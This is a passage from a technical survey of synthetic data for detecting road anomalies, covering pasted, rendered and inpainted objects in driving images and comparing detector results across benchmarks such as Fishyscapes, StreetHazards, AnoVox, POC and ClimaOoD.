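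Xia and colleagues changed more of the process. They generated about 25,000 objects with a text-to-image model and added about 19,000 from COCO. A blending program then chose a position for each object and adjusted its size and lighting. With the number of objects held constant, RPL's AP rose from 66.7 to 71.0 on FS Lost & Found and from 59.4 to 63.9 on their own test set of 468 internet photographs, many taken in bad weather. It stayed at 67.7 on Road Anomaly. The new objects were also more varied, so even these moderate gains may not come from the better blending.

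### Replacing pasted training objects with inpainted ones

*Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (2024) tests the same detectors on a composited test set and on several real ones. It presents POC, a program that uses a generative model to paint objects into street photographs, and fine-tunes three detectors on the resulting images. RPL adds a small trainable module to a frozen segmentation network. Mask2Anomaly and RbA build on a newer kind of network that groups pixels into regions and then classifies each region. Each detector had three versions: one without fine-tuning, one fine-tuned on pasted COCO objects, and one fine-tuned on inpainted objects of the same classes. The table shows the AP of each version.

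| Detector | Training objects | FS Static (pasted) | FS Lost & Found (real) | SMIYC anomaly (real) | SMIYC obstacle (real) | Road Anomaly (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPL | none | 14.0 | 1.6 | 53.0 | 45.2 | 15.0 |
| RPL | pasted | 89.6 | 58.4 | 78.3 | 94.3 | 59.2 |
| RPL | inpainted | 95.1 | 69.2 | 68.0 | 92.3 | 64.2 |
| Mask2Anomaly | none | 60.1 | 36.8 | 93.0 | 73.6 | 55.7 |
| Mask2Anomaly | pasted | 88.4 | 64.5 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 78.9 |
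| Mask2Anomaly | inpainted | 87.0 | 73.0 | 92.1 | 96.0 | 78.0 |
| RbA | none | 59.2 | 61.0 | 86.9 | 95.9 | 78.4 |
| RbA | pasted | 72.2 | 70.9 | 91.1 | 98.2 | 83.4 |
| RbA | inpainted | 77.6 | 78.9 | 89.4 | 98.4 | 83.0 |

Switching from pasted to inpainted training objects raised RPL's AP on FS Static by 5.5 points but lowered it on the SMIYC anomaly track by 10.3 points, and its FPR95 on that track rose from 18% to 47%. A developer who tested only on FS Static would have chosen the inpainted version, which does much worse on the real photographs in SMIYC.

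The same switch raised RPL's AP by 10.8 points on FS Lost & Found, which also consists of real images. Mask2Anomaly and RbA also gained on FS Lost & Found and lost on the anomaly track, but their losses were much smaller, at 2.6 and 1.7 points. On the obstacle track and Road Anomaly, the changes were mostly small and included both gains and losses. The training set that gave better results on FS Static therefore also gave better results on some real images, but worse results on others.

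The size of RPL's drop in score is also uncertain. The scores appear to come from the public validation images, since Mask2Anomaly's 64.5 on FS Lost & Found is much closer to the 69.4 Xia and colleagues list for those images than to the 46.0 they list for the hidden ones. The public part of the SMIYC anomaly track has only ten images, so one or two difficult images could account for a change of ten points.

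The paper attributes the drop to how different SMIYC anomaly images look from Cityscapes, which may limit the benefit of realistic training objects. A limited benefit could explain a small gain but not a loss. The choice of objects also seems to matter. When the inpainted objects were of 25 kinds likely to appear on a street, such as wild animals and garbage bags, RPL's AP on the anomaly track was 78.2, the same as with pasted objects. Inpainting itself therefore did not cause the whole drop. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023), which introduced Mask2Anomaly, also warns that results can vary significantly with the set of training outliers, though it reports that Mask2Anomaly itself is stable.

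If the shortcut explanation is right, a detector that relied on paste traces should do worse on FS Static once pasted objects are removed from its training. In this table, Mask2Anomaly did 1.3 points worse on FS Static while improving by 8.5 on FS Lost & Found. But RPL and RbA both improved on FS Static by more than five points. Either those two detectors had not relied much on paste traces, or inpainting leaves traces similar enough to serve the same purpose. An inpainted object also has slightly unusual texture, and POC blends it in with a blurred mask, much as Fishyscapes smooths the edges of its cut-outs.

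### Evidence that pasted objects teach something real

In the POC results, fine-tuning on pasted COCO objects raised AP in all twelve comparisons on real images, so none of the three detectors had learned only to find cut-outs. Mask2Anomaly gained 27.7 points on FS Lost & Found, which has real objects, and 28.3 on FS Static, which has pasted ones. RbA gained 9.9 and 13.1 points, respectively. If most of the benefit had come from paste traces, the gains on real images should have been much smaller.

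The experiments of Zhang and colleagues support the same conclusion. Before fine-tuning, their network's MaxLogit score had an AP of 18.8 on FS Lost & Found. Fine-tuning on ordinary pasted objects raised it to 51.8, and aligning the objects' style added another 16 points. Even if alignment helped only by removing a shortcut, the unaligned images had already produced two thirds of the total improvement.

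Anomaly scores can also help show whether a detector relies on traces of insertion. Real objects have no such traces, so a detector that depended on them would score real objects lower than synthetic ones. *Placing Objects in Context* compares the distributions of scores across test sets and finds that anomalous pixels score very high on all of them, real or inpainted. The scores of normal pixels vary more, and they are higher where the scenes look unlike Cityscapes. This suggests that detectors do worse on such images mainly because they raise more false alarms, and less because they miss the real objects. However, a comparison of typical scores can hide a small group of missed objects, and FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring 5% of anomalous pixels.

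Outlier exposure also works for detectors that draw boxes around objects instead of labelling pixels. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) added an "anomaly" class to standard object detectors and used inpainted objects as its training examples. ChatGPT listed 90 things that would be unusual in a street, and an image generator painted them onto free stretches of road or in place of existing cars and pedestrians. The training set had 10,702 images with 15,604 synthetic anomalies.

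The generator sometimes painted another car when instructed to paint a different object, such as a penguin. Without correction, the training data would have contained generated cars labeled "anomaly". These cars differ from ordinary ones only in being generated, so the detector could fit the label only by learning the traces of generation. Ilyas and colleagues used a second model to find 1,307 of these cars and restored the original photograph in each place. That raised the detector's AP on ordinary cars from 51.0 to 54.7.

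Their correction removes the wrong labels, but the detector can still use the shortcut. Because they restored the original cars, the training images contain no generated cars labelled "car". Every generated object that keeps a label is an anomaly, so the traces coincide with the anomaly label, as they do in FS Static. Keeping the generated cars and labelling them correctly would have made the traces a less reliable sign of an anomaly.

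The detector nevertheless learned to find real objects. The table shows its AP on three sets of real photographs as the share of inpainted training images increases. This AP is calculated from boxes and averaged over increasingly strict requirements for overlap with the true box, so it isn't comparable with the pixel figures above.

| AP on | No inpainted images | 25% of them | 50% of them | All of them |
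|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIYC obstacle | 12.0 | 46.4 | 48.2 | 48.7 |
| SMIYC anomaly | 2.4 | 26.1 | 26.2 | 26.0 |
| Lost and Found | 5.2 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 32.2 |
| Ordinary objects | 40.4 | 40.0 | 39.9 | 38.7 |

A quarter of the synthetic anomalies provided most of the benefit and barely reduced the detection of ordinary objects. In a related comparison on the obstacle track, training on synthetic anomalies raised the number of real obstacles found from 142 to 474 out of 557, while false alarms rose from 144 to 471. The baseline was weak because the version trained without synthetic anomalies had no class for unknown objects, so Ilyas and colleagues counted all its detections as anomalies. Still, the improvement is too large to come from traces of pasting, which the test photographs do not contain.

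Ilyas and colleagues also checked whether the detector had just memorized the kinds of object on ChatGPT's list. Twenty of the 90 kinds occur in the test sets. For one detector, removing those twenty from the training images lowered AP by at most 1.5 points, while removing twenty kinds that do not occur in the test sets lowered it by less than one point. For another detector, AP on Lost and Found fell by 3.6 points after the first removal and by 4.1 points after the second.

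## How whole scenes with anomalies are rendered

Pasting leaves traces because the object and the street come from different pictures. A driving simulator can avoid this by rendering both together, so that the same virtual sun lights a stray cow and the road under it, but then the road is artificial too.

### From a virtual town to a labelled image

Most rendered test sets for street anomalies come from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on Unreal Engine, a video game engine. *CARLA* (2017), the paper that introduced the simulator, describes a world assembled from 3D models of fixed objects, such as buildings and traffic signs, and moving ones, such as cars and pedestrians. The user sets the weather, the light and the amount of traffic.

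*Frame-To-Frame Consistent Semantic Segmentation* (2020) describes a typical recording in a driving simulator. A script loads a town, places vehicles around the map and adds a car that carries the camera. Recording starts three to ten seconds later, when that car has picked up speed. The recordings cover nine kinds of weather. To turn such recordings into an anomaly test, researchers import 3D models of objects that the simulator lacks and write a rule for where they appear.

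CARLA tags each object with its class on creation, and a virtual camera records the tag at every pixel (*SELMA*, 2022). The masks are therefore exact and need no manual labeling.

### StreetHazards

Hendrycks and colleagues built StreetHazards because they considered pasted objects too easy to spot. It is the rendered half of their CAOS benchmark, and the other half, BDD-Anomaly, consists of real photographs. They spent several months modifying CARLA and Unreal Engine so that imported objects would be lit correctly. Only the test images contain anomalies. The 5,125 training images come from three towns, the 1,031 validation images from a fourth, and the 1,500 test images from two more.

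The anomalies come from 250 models in two 3D libraries. They include dogs, sofas and refrigerators, but also whales, pirate ships and a lunar module. Hendrycks and colleagues left out playground equipment and trees because the simulator already contains them. They kept motorcycles and fire trucks, although "vehicle" is one of the twelve training classes. A detector can therefore lose points for treating a motorcycle as an ordinary vehicle.

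StreetHazards corrects the lighting of FS Static but shares its problems with size and position. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the objects' sizes and locations may be unrealistic. In their 2023 survey, Bogdoll and colleagues add that most of the anomalies are in places that don't matter for driving, and that the camera moves inconsistently, as if steered by hand.

Hendrycks and colleagues also state that rendered anomalies are "significantly more difficult to detect" than pasted ones, but they did not test the same detector on both. Maximum softmax probability had a better FPR95 on StreetHazards (33.7%) than on FS Static (39.8%). These figures come from different networks and were averaged differently, so they don't refute the claim. The claim may still be true of detectors that rely on traces of pasting.

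### AnoVox adds lidar and sudden braking

*AnoVox* (Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues, 2024) presents a rendered test set with anomalies in the lane ahead. It contains 1,228 simulated drives of 20 seconds each, recorded ten times a second by cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

The user chooses the camera car's sensors, the surroundings and the type of anomaly, and the software then plans each drive. The camera car follows a set route, and the traffic lights along it turn green so that the car reaches the anomaly in time. Because objects in the lane cause traffic jams, the software reroutes the other cars. These cars follow a different driving program from the one in the training data, and they have their own labels so that evaluators can exclude them.

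AnoVox has 178 anomalous objects: 67 oddities such as Pokémon figures, 53 household items, 33 animals, 12 natural objects such as rocks, nine falling objects and four large aircraft. The software places the oddities, household items and animals near the centre of the lane. The researchers positioned the rest by hand in an open area.

AnoVox also includes a behavioural anomaly, in which the car ahead brakes suddenly. The car looks ordinary, so a detector has to use the sequence of frames. The car's pixels count as anomalous while it brakes. To keep the event new to the detector, Bogdoll and colleagues removed training drives in which other vehicles braked hard. They included only this behaviour because such scenarios take a lot of engineering. *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes AnoVox for concentrating on odd objects and neglecting odd behaviour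 such as sudden turns and lane crossings.

AnoVox defines an anomaly as anything absent from the training data, whereas most earlier benchmarks define it as anything outside the Cityscapes classes. Users can enforce AnoVox's definition in a simulator because they control everything that appears in training. A large collection of real driving video would almost certainly contain some unlabelled anomalies.

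Bogdoll and colleagues tested two detectors, RbA on camera images and REAL on lidar, after training both on 2,975 rendered frames without anomalies. To compare the sensors, they divided the space around the car into half-metre cubes and scored each cube. The results were close to chance (an AuROC of 50), with 57.3 for RbA and 43.3 for REAL. Both had an FPR95 of 100%, although RbA's had been below 12% on three sets of real images.

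They attribute the poor results partly to the tiny share of anomalous cubes, but neither AuROC nor FPR95 depends on that share. They also suggest that the anomalies are hard to detect because the same graphics engine renders them and the street in the same style. But real objects in real photographs also match their surroundings in style, and RbA did well on those. The conversion to cubes may matter more, since Bogdoll and colleagues report higher scores on the original sensor data.

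### Measuring how late a detector responds

A correct mask is of little use if it arrives after the car has reached the object. Tian, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Latency-aware Road Anomaly Segmentation in Videos*, therefore modified CARLA to place objects 10 to 50 metres ahead of the camera car, and recorded ten-second videos at 60 frames per second. If a detector needs Δ frames to process an image, they compare its output with the true mask Δ frames later:

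score = average over t of M(prediction for frame t, true mask of frame t + Δ)

M is any of the usual metrics, such as AP or FPR95. The high frame rate lets the test measure delays more precisely. PEBAL takes 587 milliseconds per image, or about 35 frames. A car at 50 km/h travels about 8 metres in that time.

Tian and colleagues also used a generative network to redraw the same videos in the style of Cityscapes and of nuScenes, another set of real driving images. The network receives the simulator's data on depth, surface direction and material, which helps it keep shapes in place. The table shows their results for five detectors. The FPR95 figures are for the original rendering.

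| Method | Time per image | FPR95, no delay | FPR95, with delay | AP, original | AP, Cityscapes style | AP, nuScenes style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SML | 33 ms | 9.0 | 11.1 | 67.4 | 38.4 | 25.8 |
| RPL | 19 ms | 5.0 | 9.9 | 64.7 | 70.5 | 69.4 |
| PEBAL | 587 ms | 7.1 | 63.7 | 52.5 | 32.5 | 35.9 |
| DenseHybrid | 22 ms | 4.9 | 20.7 | 38.1 | 45.0 | 34.0 |
| GMMSeg | 366 ms | 66.2 | 65.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

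PEBAL performs nearly as well as the fastest methods when delay is ignored, but its false positive rate rises ninefold when delay is counted. GMMSeg is also slow, but it was already so inaccurate that its accuracy could not fall much further. Factors other than delay also affect the metric. DenseHybrid takes only 3 milliseconds longer than RPL, yet its false positive rate quadruples while RPL's doubles, possibly because a detector whose high scores stop sharply at the object's outline misses more pixels when the outline moves.

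The last three columns are evidence on whether a rendered test can rank detectors. The objects, their positions and the share of anomalous pixels are the same in all three versions, but SML falls from first place in the original to third in the Cityscapes style and fourth in the nuScenes style. Spearman's rank correlation with the original order is 0.5 for the Cityscapes style and 0.4 for the nuScenes style. Without GMMSeg, which is last in all three versions, the correlations drop to 0 and −0.2.

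The table shows that the look of the rendering can change which detector performs best. It cannot show how the methods would rank on a real road, because five methods are too few for a firm conclusion and the redrawn videos are not real either.

### What rendering fixes

A rendered object is lit to match the scene, casts a shadow and can be partly hidden behind a parked car. It can also stay in place through a whole video as the car carrying the camera approaches, which is necessary for testing detection delay.

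Rendering can also show events that nobody could safely stage. In *SENSE-VAD*, Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz (2026) rendered videos of events such as a child running away from a guardian, a police chase across traffic and a kidnapping. They labelled whole frames instead of pixels. For each kind of event, they also rendered a normal clip in the same setting, such as a child walking calmly beside an adult. These normal clips are a cleaner control than the familiar objects pasted into FS Web, because the two clips differ only in the event.

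They considered text-to-video models as an alternative, but these broke the laws of physics in scenes with several people and would not show children. A program that makes renderings look more like photographs didn't help either, because it distorted the physical interactions.

Nguyen and colleagues worried that a model could score well just by learning how CARLA renders things, so they added real clips of normal driving and of staged incidents, such as a person dropping boxes onto the road. For safety and consent, the staged clips show only adults. The simulated scenes with children are among the strongest reasons to use a simulator, but there are no matching real clips to check the results against.

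### What rendering costs

A network trained on Cityscapes may raise false alarms on ordinary virtual houses, because rendered images differ from its training images. To avoid this domain shift, researchers usually train the network on rendered streets too, as in StreetHazards, AnoVox and the latency benchmark. But the network in a car would be trained on real streets, so a good score is evidence for the method only if the method works equally well after such training.

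The simulated world also has little variety. *SynDrone* (2023) counts 24 models of car, six of truck, four of motorbike and three of bicycle in CARLA, and just over 40 of buildings, spread across eight towns. A detector can learn almost everything that is normal in such a world, whereas real cities constantly present it with cars and houses it has never seen. Rendered tests may therefore understate false alarms.

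The anomalous objects in StreetHazards come from different model libraries than the towns, so their shapes or textures could differ in detail. A detector could then respond to that difference rather than to the anomaly itself, much as it might respond to the edge of a pasted object. None of these benchmarks includes a test for this, which would require importing ordinary cars from the same libraries as the anomalous objects.

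### Eight detectors on AnoVox

Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026), in *AD4AD*, compared eight detectors of a kind that factories use to find defects in products. These detectors learn only from normal images and need no class labels. Genilotti and colleagues chose AnoVox after rejecting the better-known test sets for these reasons:

| Test set | Objection |
|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Too little variety of roads |
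| Fishyscapes | Artificial anomalies |
| StreetHazards | Unrealistic anomalies in irrelevant places |
| BDD-Anomaly | Unsuitable choice of anomalous classes |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, both tracks | No images without anomalies |

The last objection is strong, because a test set without normal images cannot be used to measure how often a detector raises an alarm when there is no anomaly. The objection to Fishyscapes is weaker, because the anomalies in AnoVox are also artificial, and so are its streets.

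The experiments used 1,850 camera frames from ten road scenes and ran most of the detectors on four networks that extract image features. The table gives results for the two larger networks, WideResNet and DeiT-Small, on a scale of 0 to 100. Image F1 measures how well a detector picks out the frames that contain an anomaly, and pixel AP measures how well it locates the anomaly within the frame.

| Detector | Image F1, WideResNet | Pixel AP, WideResNet | Image F1, DeiT-Small | Pixel AP, DeiT-Small |
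|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinomaly | – | – | 94 | 66 |
| CFA | 86 | 68 | 48 | 47 |
| PaDiM | 91 | 28 | 91 | 46 |
| STFPM | 77 | 34 | 73 | 42 |
| FastFlow | 85 | 17 | 97 | 39 |
| RD4AD | 88 | 16 | 82 | 17 |
| PatchCore | 97 | 9 | 95 | 2 |
| SuperSimpleNet | 72 | 3 | 38 | 1 |

Dinomaly learns to reconstruct the features of normal images and flags whatever it reconstructs badly. It did well on both measures. A version with a smaller network had the same pixel AP of 66 and used 38 megabytes of memory instead of 149. Dinomaly tended to miss small or distant objects, and bends in the road sometimes caused it to mark the wrong area.

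PatchCore, which compares each patch of an image with stored normal patches, almost always identified which frames contained an anomaly but rarely located the object. Genilotti and colleagues think this is because it ignores each patch's position in the image. It may instead respond to something else that distinguishes those frames. The F1 scores are optimistic because they use the threshold that works best on the test labels, as in the default setting of SegmentMeIfYouCan.

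No published study appears to have tested whether this ranking holds on real images. Genilotti and colleagues ran the detectors only on AnoVox, so their conclusion that such methods transfer to road scenes applies only to rendered scenes. The ranking also depends on the feature network. CFA has the highest pixel AP of all with WideResNet, but with DeiT-Small it is 19 points behind Dinomaly.

### Rendered obstacles in real railway footage

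Augmented reality keeps the real background and renders only the anomaly. In *OSDaR-AR*, Nesti, D'Amico and colleagues (2026) applied it to railways, where safety rules make it hard to film obstacles on the track. They took three real 100-frame sequences recorded from a moving train and made six versions of each, adding a different object every time: a person, a rock, a fallen tree, a cow, a horse or an Indian elephant. This gives 1,800 frames.

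They used the train's lidar data to build a simple virtual copy of the track, platforms and poles. They put the object into this copy, moved a virtual camera along the path of the real one, and rendered each frame in Unreal Engine. They then cut out the rendered object, matched its brightness to the footage, blurred it according to its distance, and laid it over the real frame. They also adjusted the lidar data to account for the points the object would hide.

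The method gives the object the right size and perspective, and keeps it in roughly the same place as the train moves. To measure the error, Nesti and colleagues tracked a recognizable point, such as the top of a pole. With their corrected train positions, the rendered point was off by 19 to 77 pixels on average, depending on the sequence and camera. They can reduce this error by shifting the rendered image.

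The last step still pastes an object rendered by a graphics engine onto a camera image, so traces of the insertion again appear where the anomaly is. Only the pixels inside the object's outline are copied, so any shadow on the track is presumably lost.

De Martino and colleagues tested PixOOD on these frames in 2026. PixOOD compares the features of each image patch with typical features of the known classes. They trained it on RailSem19, a set of real railway images, and tried two general-purpose networks, DINOv2 and DINOv3, for extracting features.

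| Longer side of the image | AP, DINOv2 | FPR95, DINOv2 | AP, DINOv3 | FPR95, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1792 pixels | 43.6 | 30.1 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| 896 pixels | 46.8 | 31.6 | 24.9 | 45.6 |
| 640 pixels | 39.5 | 37.4 | 10.6 | 56.4 |

Even at the best setting, catching 95% of the anomalous pixels means also flagging nearly a third of the normal ones. Some of the errors may come from the labels. RailSem19 has a class for people, so a network that correctly recognizes the inserted person can score lower for not flagging it as an anomaly.

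Which network performs better depends on the resolution. De Martino and colleagues attribute DINOv3's decline to its larger patches, which are 16 pixels wide instead of 14. Patch size cannot be the whole explanation, because DINOv3 at 896 pixels divides the width into more patches than DINOv2 does at 640 and still has a much lower AP.

On the real images of Lost and Found, scored only on the road, DINOv2 scored 87.5 and DINOv3 scored 78.9. Their order was reversed on the railway frames at the highest resolution. This reversal isn't evidence that augmented-reality images give the wrong ranking of detectors, because the Lost and Found models were trained on Cityscapes instead of RailSem19, and the railway scores cover the whole frame, not just the area where the train runs.

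## How generative models paint objects into photographs

Rendering an obstacle into real footage requires a 3D model of the object and a virtual copy of the scene. Inpainting requires only a photograph, a marked region and a short text such as "a penguin". A generative model fills the region with something that fits both the text and the surrounding picture. It imitates light, perspective and shadows from the pictures it was trained on instead of calculating them, so they can look plausible but be physically wrong.

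### How inpainting works

The pipelines described here all use versions of Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that makes pictures from text. Developers build such a model by adding random noise to pictures and training a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the text. For inpainting, only the marked region starts as noise, and the network has to fill it with something that fits the rest of the picture.

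To save computation, Stable Diffusion works on a compressed picture. An encoder E shrinks the photograph x by a factor of eight in each direction, the network fills the region marked by a mask M, and a decoder D turns the result back into a full-size picture:

x̃ = D(denoise(E(x), M))

The decoder redraws every pixel, including those outside the marked region. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found that this removes some of the finest detail, such as sensor noise, from the whole picture. Compressing and decompressing the image accounted for 97% of the change in the background. When they restored the original pixels outside the marked region, the accuracy of one of the programs they tested for recognizing AI-edited images fell from 94% to 55%, barely above chance, so it had mostly relied on the redrawn background rather than the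 painted object.

An anomaly detector might respond to the same trace, but this would raise its score only if the trace lies mainly on the anomalous pixels. That depends on how much of the generated picture ends up in the test image.

### Random boxes

Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, painted objects into Cityscapes photographs. Their program works through these steps:

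1. Choose a square box at random in the lower three quarters of the photograph, with sides between a quarter and half of the photograph's height.
2. Crop a larger square, 1.5 times as wide and high, with the box in the middle, and resize it to 512 by 512 pixels. The margin provides surroundings for the model to match.
3. Fill the box with noise, leave the margin alone, and remove the noise with the prompt "A photo of an [object]".
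4. Find the object's outline with Grounded Segment Anything, a program that locates and outlines whatever a text names.
5. Resize the square and paste it back into the photograph.
6. Add a moderate amount of noise and remove it again, which hides the visible edge of the square.

In the paper's main text, the last step refines the entire image, but in the appendix it refines only the inpainted region. This matters because refining the entire image would also leave the decoder's trace on the background.

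Cityscapes photographs are 1,024 pixels high, so the boxes measure 256 to 512 pixels. The objects are therefore mostly large and close, so Loiseau and colleagues compare their images with the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan rather than its obstacle track, which has small objects. For about two thirds of the boxes, the square with its margin is larger than 512 pixels, so the program shrinks it before painting and enlarges it afterwards. This probably leaves the square slightly blurrier than the rest of the photograph.

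The 42 object types include a sofa, a bathtub, a dolphin, a zebra and an arcade machine. They also include a baby, although Cityscapes has a class for people. Children are not anomalies, so Blum and colleagues removed them from FS Lost & Found.

The program produced 23,040 images without human help. Loiseau and colleagues then picked out 656 that looked realistic, or about 3%. They rejected images with clashing colours or partial objects, such as an animal's head without a body. They did not search exhaustively, so the 3% may understate the share of realistic images.

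The hand-picked images became part of an official competition, which Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024) describe in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*. They count 26 object classes in these images, so the selection seems to have removed 16 of the 42 types. The competition's out-of-distribution score combines results on the inpainted images and on real images from SegmentMeIfYouCan, so it does not show whether a method did well on both.

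Loiseau and colleagues found that results on the hand-picked images matched results on real images more closely than those on the full set did. The selection made almost no difference for training. The detector RbA reached an AP of 84.9 on the real anomaly track after training on the hand-picked images and 84.8 after training on all of them.

### Objects on the road

*Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* presents POC, a program that adds objects to sensible places in a photograph. Grounded Segment Anything first outlines the area that matches a text prompt, usually "the road". POC then picks a region of random size and position within that area or, for birds only, anywhere in the image. Stable Diffusion paints the object into a square crop around the region.

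Next, Grounded Segment Anything looks for the object in the painted region. If it finds nothing, POC rejects the image as a failed generation. Otherwise, POC uses the object's outline as the mask. POC searches only the painted region because searching the full image often marked other things as the object.

In the last step, POC restores most of the original photograph by pasting the painted object back into it. It uses the usual pasting formula but blurs the edge of the mask so that the object fades into its surroundings.

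The POC paper also tested InstructPix2Pix, which edits a picture according to a written instruction and doesn't need a marked region. It tended to replace existing objects instead of adding new ones. In some images, the new object replaced the Mercedes star on the hood of the recording car.

POC was used to make three test sets: one from Cityscapes, one from Indian street photographs, and one from photographs taken at night or in bad weather. All three have the same 25 kinds of anomaly, so that a difference in scores between sets reflects the background. The anomalies include garbage bags, strollers and dumped mattresses, as well as unlikely ones such as crocodiles and llamas.

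### Placement, shadows and the background

| | Loiseau and colleagues | POC |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Anywhere in the lower three quarters | Usually on the road |
| Part of the generated picture that remains | The whole square | The object and a soft rim |
| Shadow | Can extend to the edge of the box | Only the part close to the object |
| Changes to the background | Possible throughout the square | Mostly within the rim |
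| Failed generations | Removed only by hand-picking | Rejected automatically |

In a test of POC's guided placement, people compared pairs of images, one with the object on the road and one with it at a random position. They found the guided version more realistic in 43% of cases and the random version in 18%, and had no clear preference in 39%. The advantage is clear but smaller than one might expect, partly because roads fill much of a Cityscapes photograph, so a random position is often on the road too. The painted object also changes with its position, so some choices may have reflected how the object looked rather than where it was.

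Neither method handles shadows fully. POC's developers say that the blurred mask preserves some shadows and reflections, but it can do so only near the object's outline, so a long evening shadow would be cut off. The method of Loiseau and colleagues can keep more of the shadow because it pastes back everything in the square, but this can also change nearby lane markings or part of a parked car, and those pixels are still labeled as normal.

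In a second study, people compared POC's blending with an extra pass that adds noise to the finished image and removes it again, similar to the last step of Loiseau and colleagues' method. The pass made no significant improvement in 71% of cases and clearly reduced realism in 25%, and people preferred it in only 4%. It garbled shop names and traffic signs far from the object. Such a pass may still be useful in Loiseau and colleagues' method, which, unlike POC, leaves the edge of a square to hide.

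Both studies compare one synthetic image with another, so they cannot show how closely either resembles a photograph. In a different experiment, POC's developers painted animals and familiar objects into Cityscapes, trained networks to label them, and tested the networks on photographs of real animals in Pascal VOC. One network, Segmenter, scored 93.1 for the overlap between predicted and true areas, compared with 94.8 after training on real Pascal images, so painted animals must share many features with real ones. An older network, DeepLabv3+, scored only 28.1, compared with 80.6 after training on real images. It also did poorly on familiar classes in Pascal after training on the original Cityscapes, so the weakness may lie more in the network than in the painted animals.

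### Painting familiar objects as a control

POC's blending restores the original background, which leaves almost all traces of generation on the object. This is a drawback for testing because a detector could use those traces to find the object. Painting familiar objects into some images by the same process is one way to check for this. If a detector flags a painted car, it is probably reacting to the insertion, because a car is not an anomaly.

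Painted cars are a better control than the pasted cars in FS Web because the same model paints both the cars and the anomalies. POC's test sets include painted cars, people, riders, buses, bicycles and motorcycles, all counted as normal. The POC paper reports no separate score for these objects, so if a detector often flagged them, the only sign would be a somewhat lower overall score.

Loiseau and colleagues compared how 40 segmentation networks, all trained only on Cityscapes, responded to painted cars, real cars and painted anomalies. The responses to painted cars were close to those for real cars and far from those for painted anomalies, so being generated was not enough to make an object look anomalous to these networks.

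The result leaves several possibilities open:

- Traces may matter only when a network is already unsure. A car produces such a strong "car" response that a slight oddity in texture may not affect it. The same oddity might raise the anomaly score of a penguin, which resembles none of the 19 classes.
- The generator may draw cars better than penguins in a street, in which case the anomalies have more traces than the control objects.
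- The 40 networks had never seen a generated object, so they had no chance to learn that generated texture means "anomaly". Detectors trained on inpainted anomalies did have that chance, and the experiment did not include them.

The test can also fail in the other direction. A car with five wheels, or one halfway up a wall, might get a high anomaly score because it really does look strange.

POC's results provide some evidence on whether detectors trained on inpainted objects learn to detect the inpainting itself. If they do, this training should help most on inpainted test images. The table shows how much AP rose when inpainted training objects replaced pasted ones of the same classes.

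| Detector | Gain on POC's Cityscapes test set (inpainted) | Gain on FS Lost & Found (real) |
|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| RPL | 5.9 | 10.8 |
| RbA | 2.9 | 8.0 |

All three detectors gained more on the real images than on POC's test set, which would be surprising if they had mainly learned to find inpainting. But the comparison is uneven, because the detectors already had an AP of 88 to 94 on POC's test set when trained with pasted objects, leaving little room to improve.

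### Generating the weather as well

POC and the method of Loiseau and colleagues keep the original street. *ClimaOoD*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, generates a new one as well. Stable Diffusion creates the street from a map that gives the class of every pixel and a text describing the place, weather and time of day. A second component then selects boxes in the drivable area, and an inpainting model fills them with anomalies. *Generalize or Detect?* (2024) also combines new objects with changes to the whole scene, but only to make training data.

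The boxes get smaller with distance, according to the rule

height of box = H / y

where H is the height of the image and y is the box's vertical position. For distant boxes to be smaller, y has to be measured from the bottom edge. The rule ignores what the object is, so a dog and a horse at the same distance get boxes of the same size.

ClimaOoD generates the street as well as the object, so traces of generation are no longer confined to the object. Painting the object in a second round may still leave a difference between it and the street, and ClimaOoD has no familiar objects painted in the same way to test for this. Generating the street also has the drawback that the images contain no real streets.

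The 10,230 training images show 93 kinds of anomaly in six kinds of place, including tunnels and gas stations, and in six conditions: clear, cloudy, rain, fog, snow and night. The developers picked the 1,200 test images by hand from this training set, so a detector trained on the whole set cannot be fairly tested on them.

*ClimaOoD* measures realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a standard network extracts from two sets of images. Lower is better. The paper reports an FID of 175 between its images and the real images of the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track. This figure is hard to interpret on its own, because Loiseau and colleagues found an FID of 185 to 237 between Cityscapes and another set of real street photographs, which they attribute to differences in layout. FID is more useful for comparing versions of the same pipeline. Without the rule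 for box size, ClimaOoD's FID rises to 190, which suggests that the rule helps. Removing the rule also weakens a correlation with real results, of the kind Loiseau and colleagues report, but no human study backs any of these figures.

The developers also trained four detectors on ClimaOoD and tested them on real images. In the table, the first number is each detector's AP before this training and the second is its AP afterward. The last column gives each detector's AP on the ClimaOoD test images before the training.

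| Detector | FS Lost & Found | Road Anomaly | SMIYC anomaly | SMIYC obstacle | ClimaOoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 78.3 → 81.3 | 88.6 → 90.5 | 89.4 → 91.3 | 98.4 → 98.0 | 51.0 |
| RPL | 70.6 → 75.9 | 71.6 → 78.9 | 88.5 → 91.1 | 96.7 → 97.5 | 77.3 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 69.5 → 74.2 | 80.1 → 83.7 | 95.5 → 95.0 | 92.8 → 95.3 | 59.0 |
| UNO | 74.5 → 80.1 | 87.2 → 89.8 | 90.3 → 92.0 | 80.1 → 84.4 | 80.5 |

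AP rose in 14 of 16 cases, by about three points on average. Some of the gain comes from the variety of places and weather in the training images. When the developers trained RbA and RPL on an equally large set showing only city streets in clear weather, AP on the SMIYC anomaly track rose a little under half as much as it did with the varied set.

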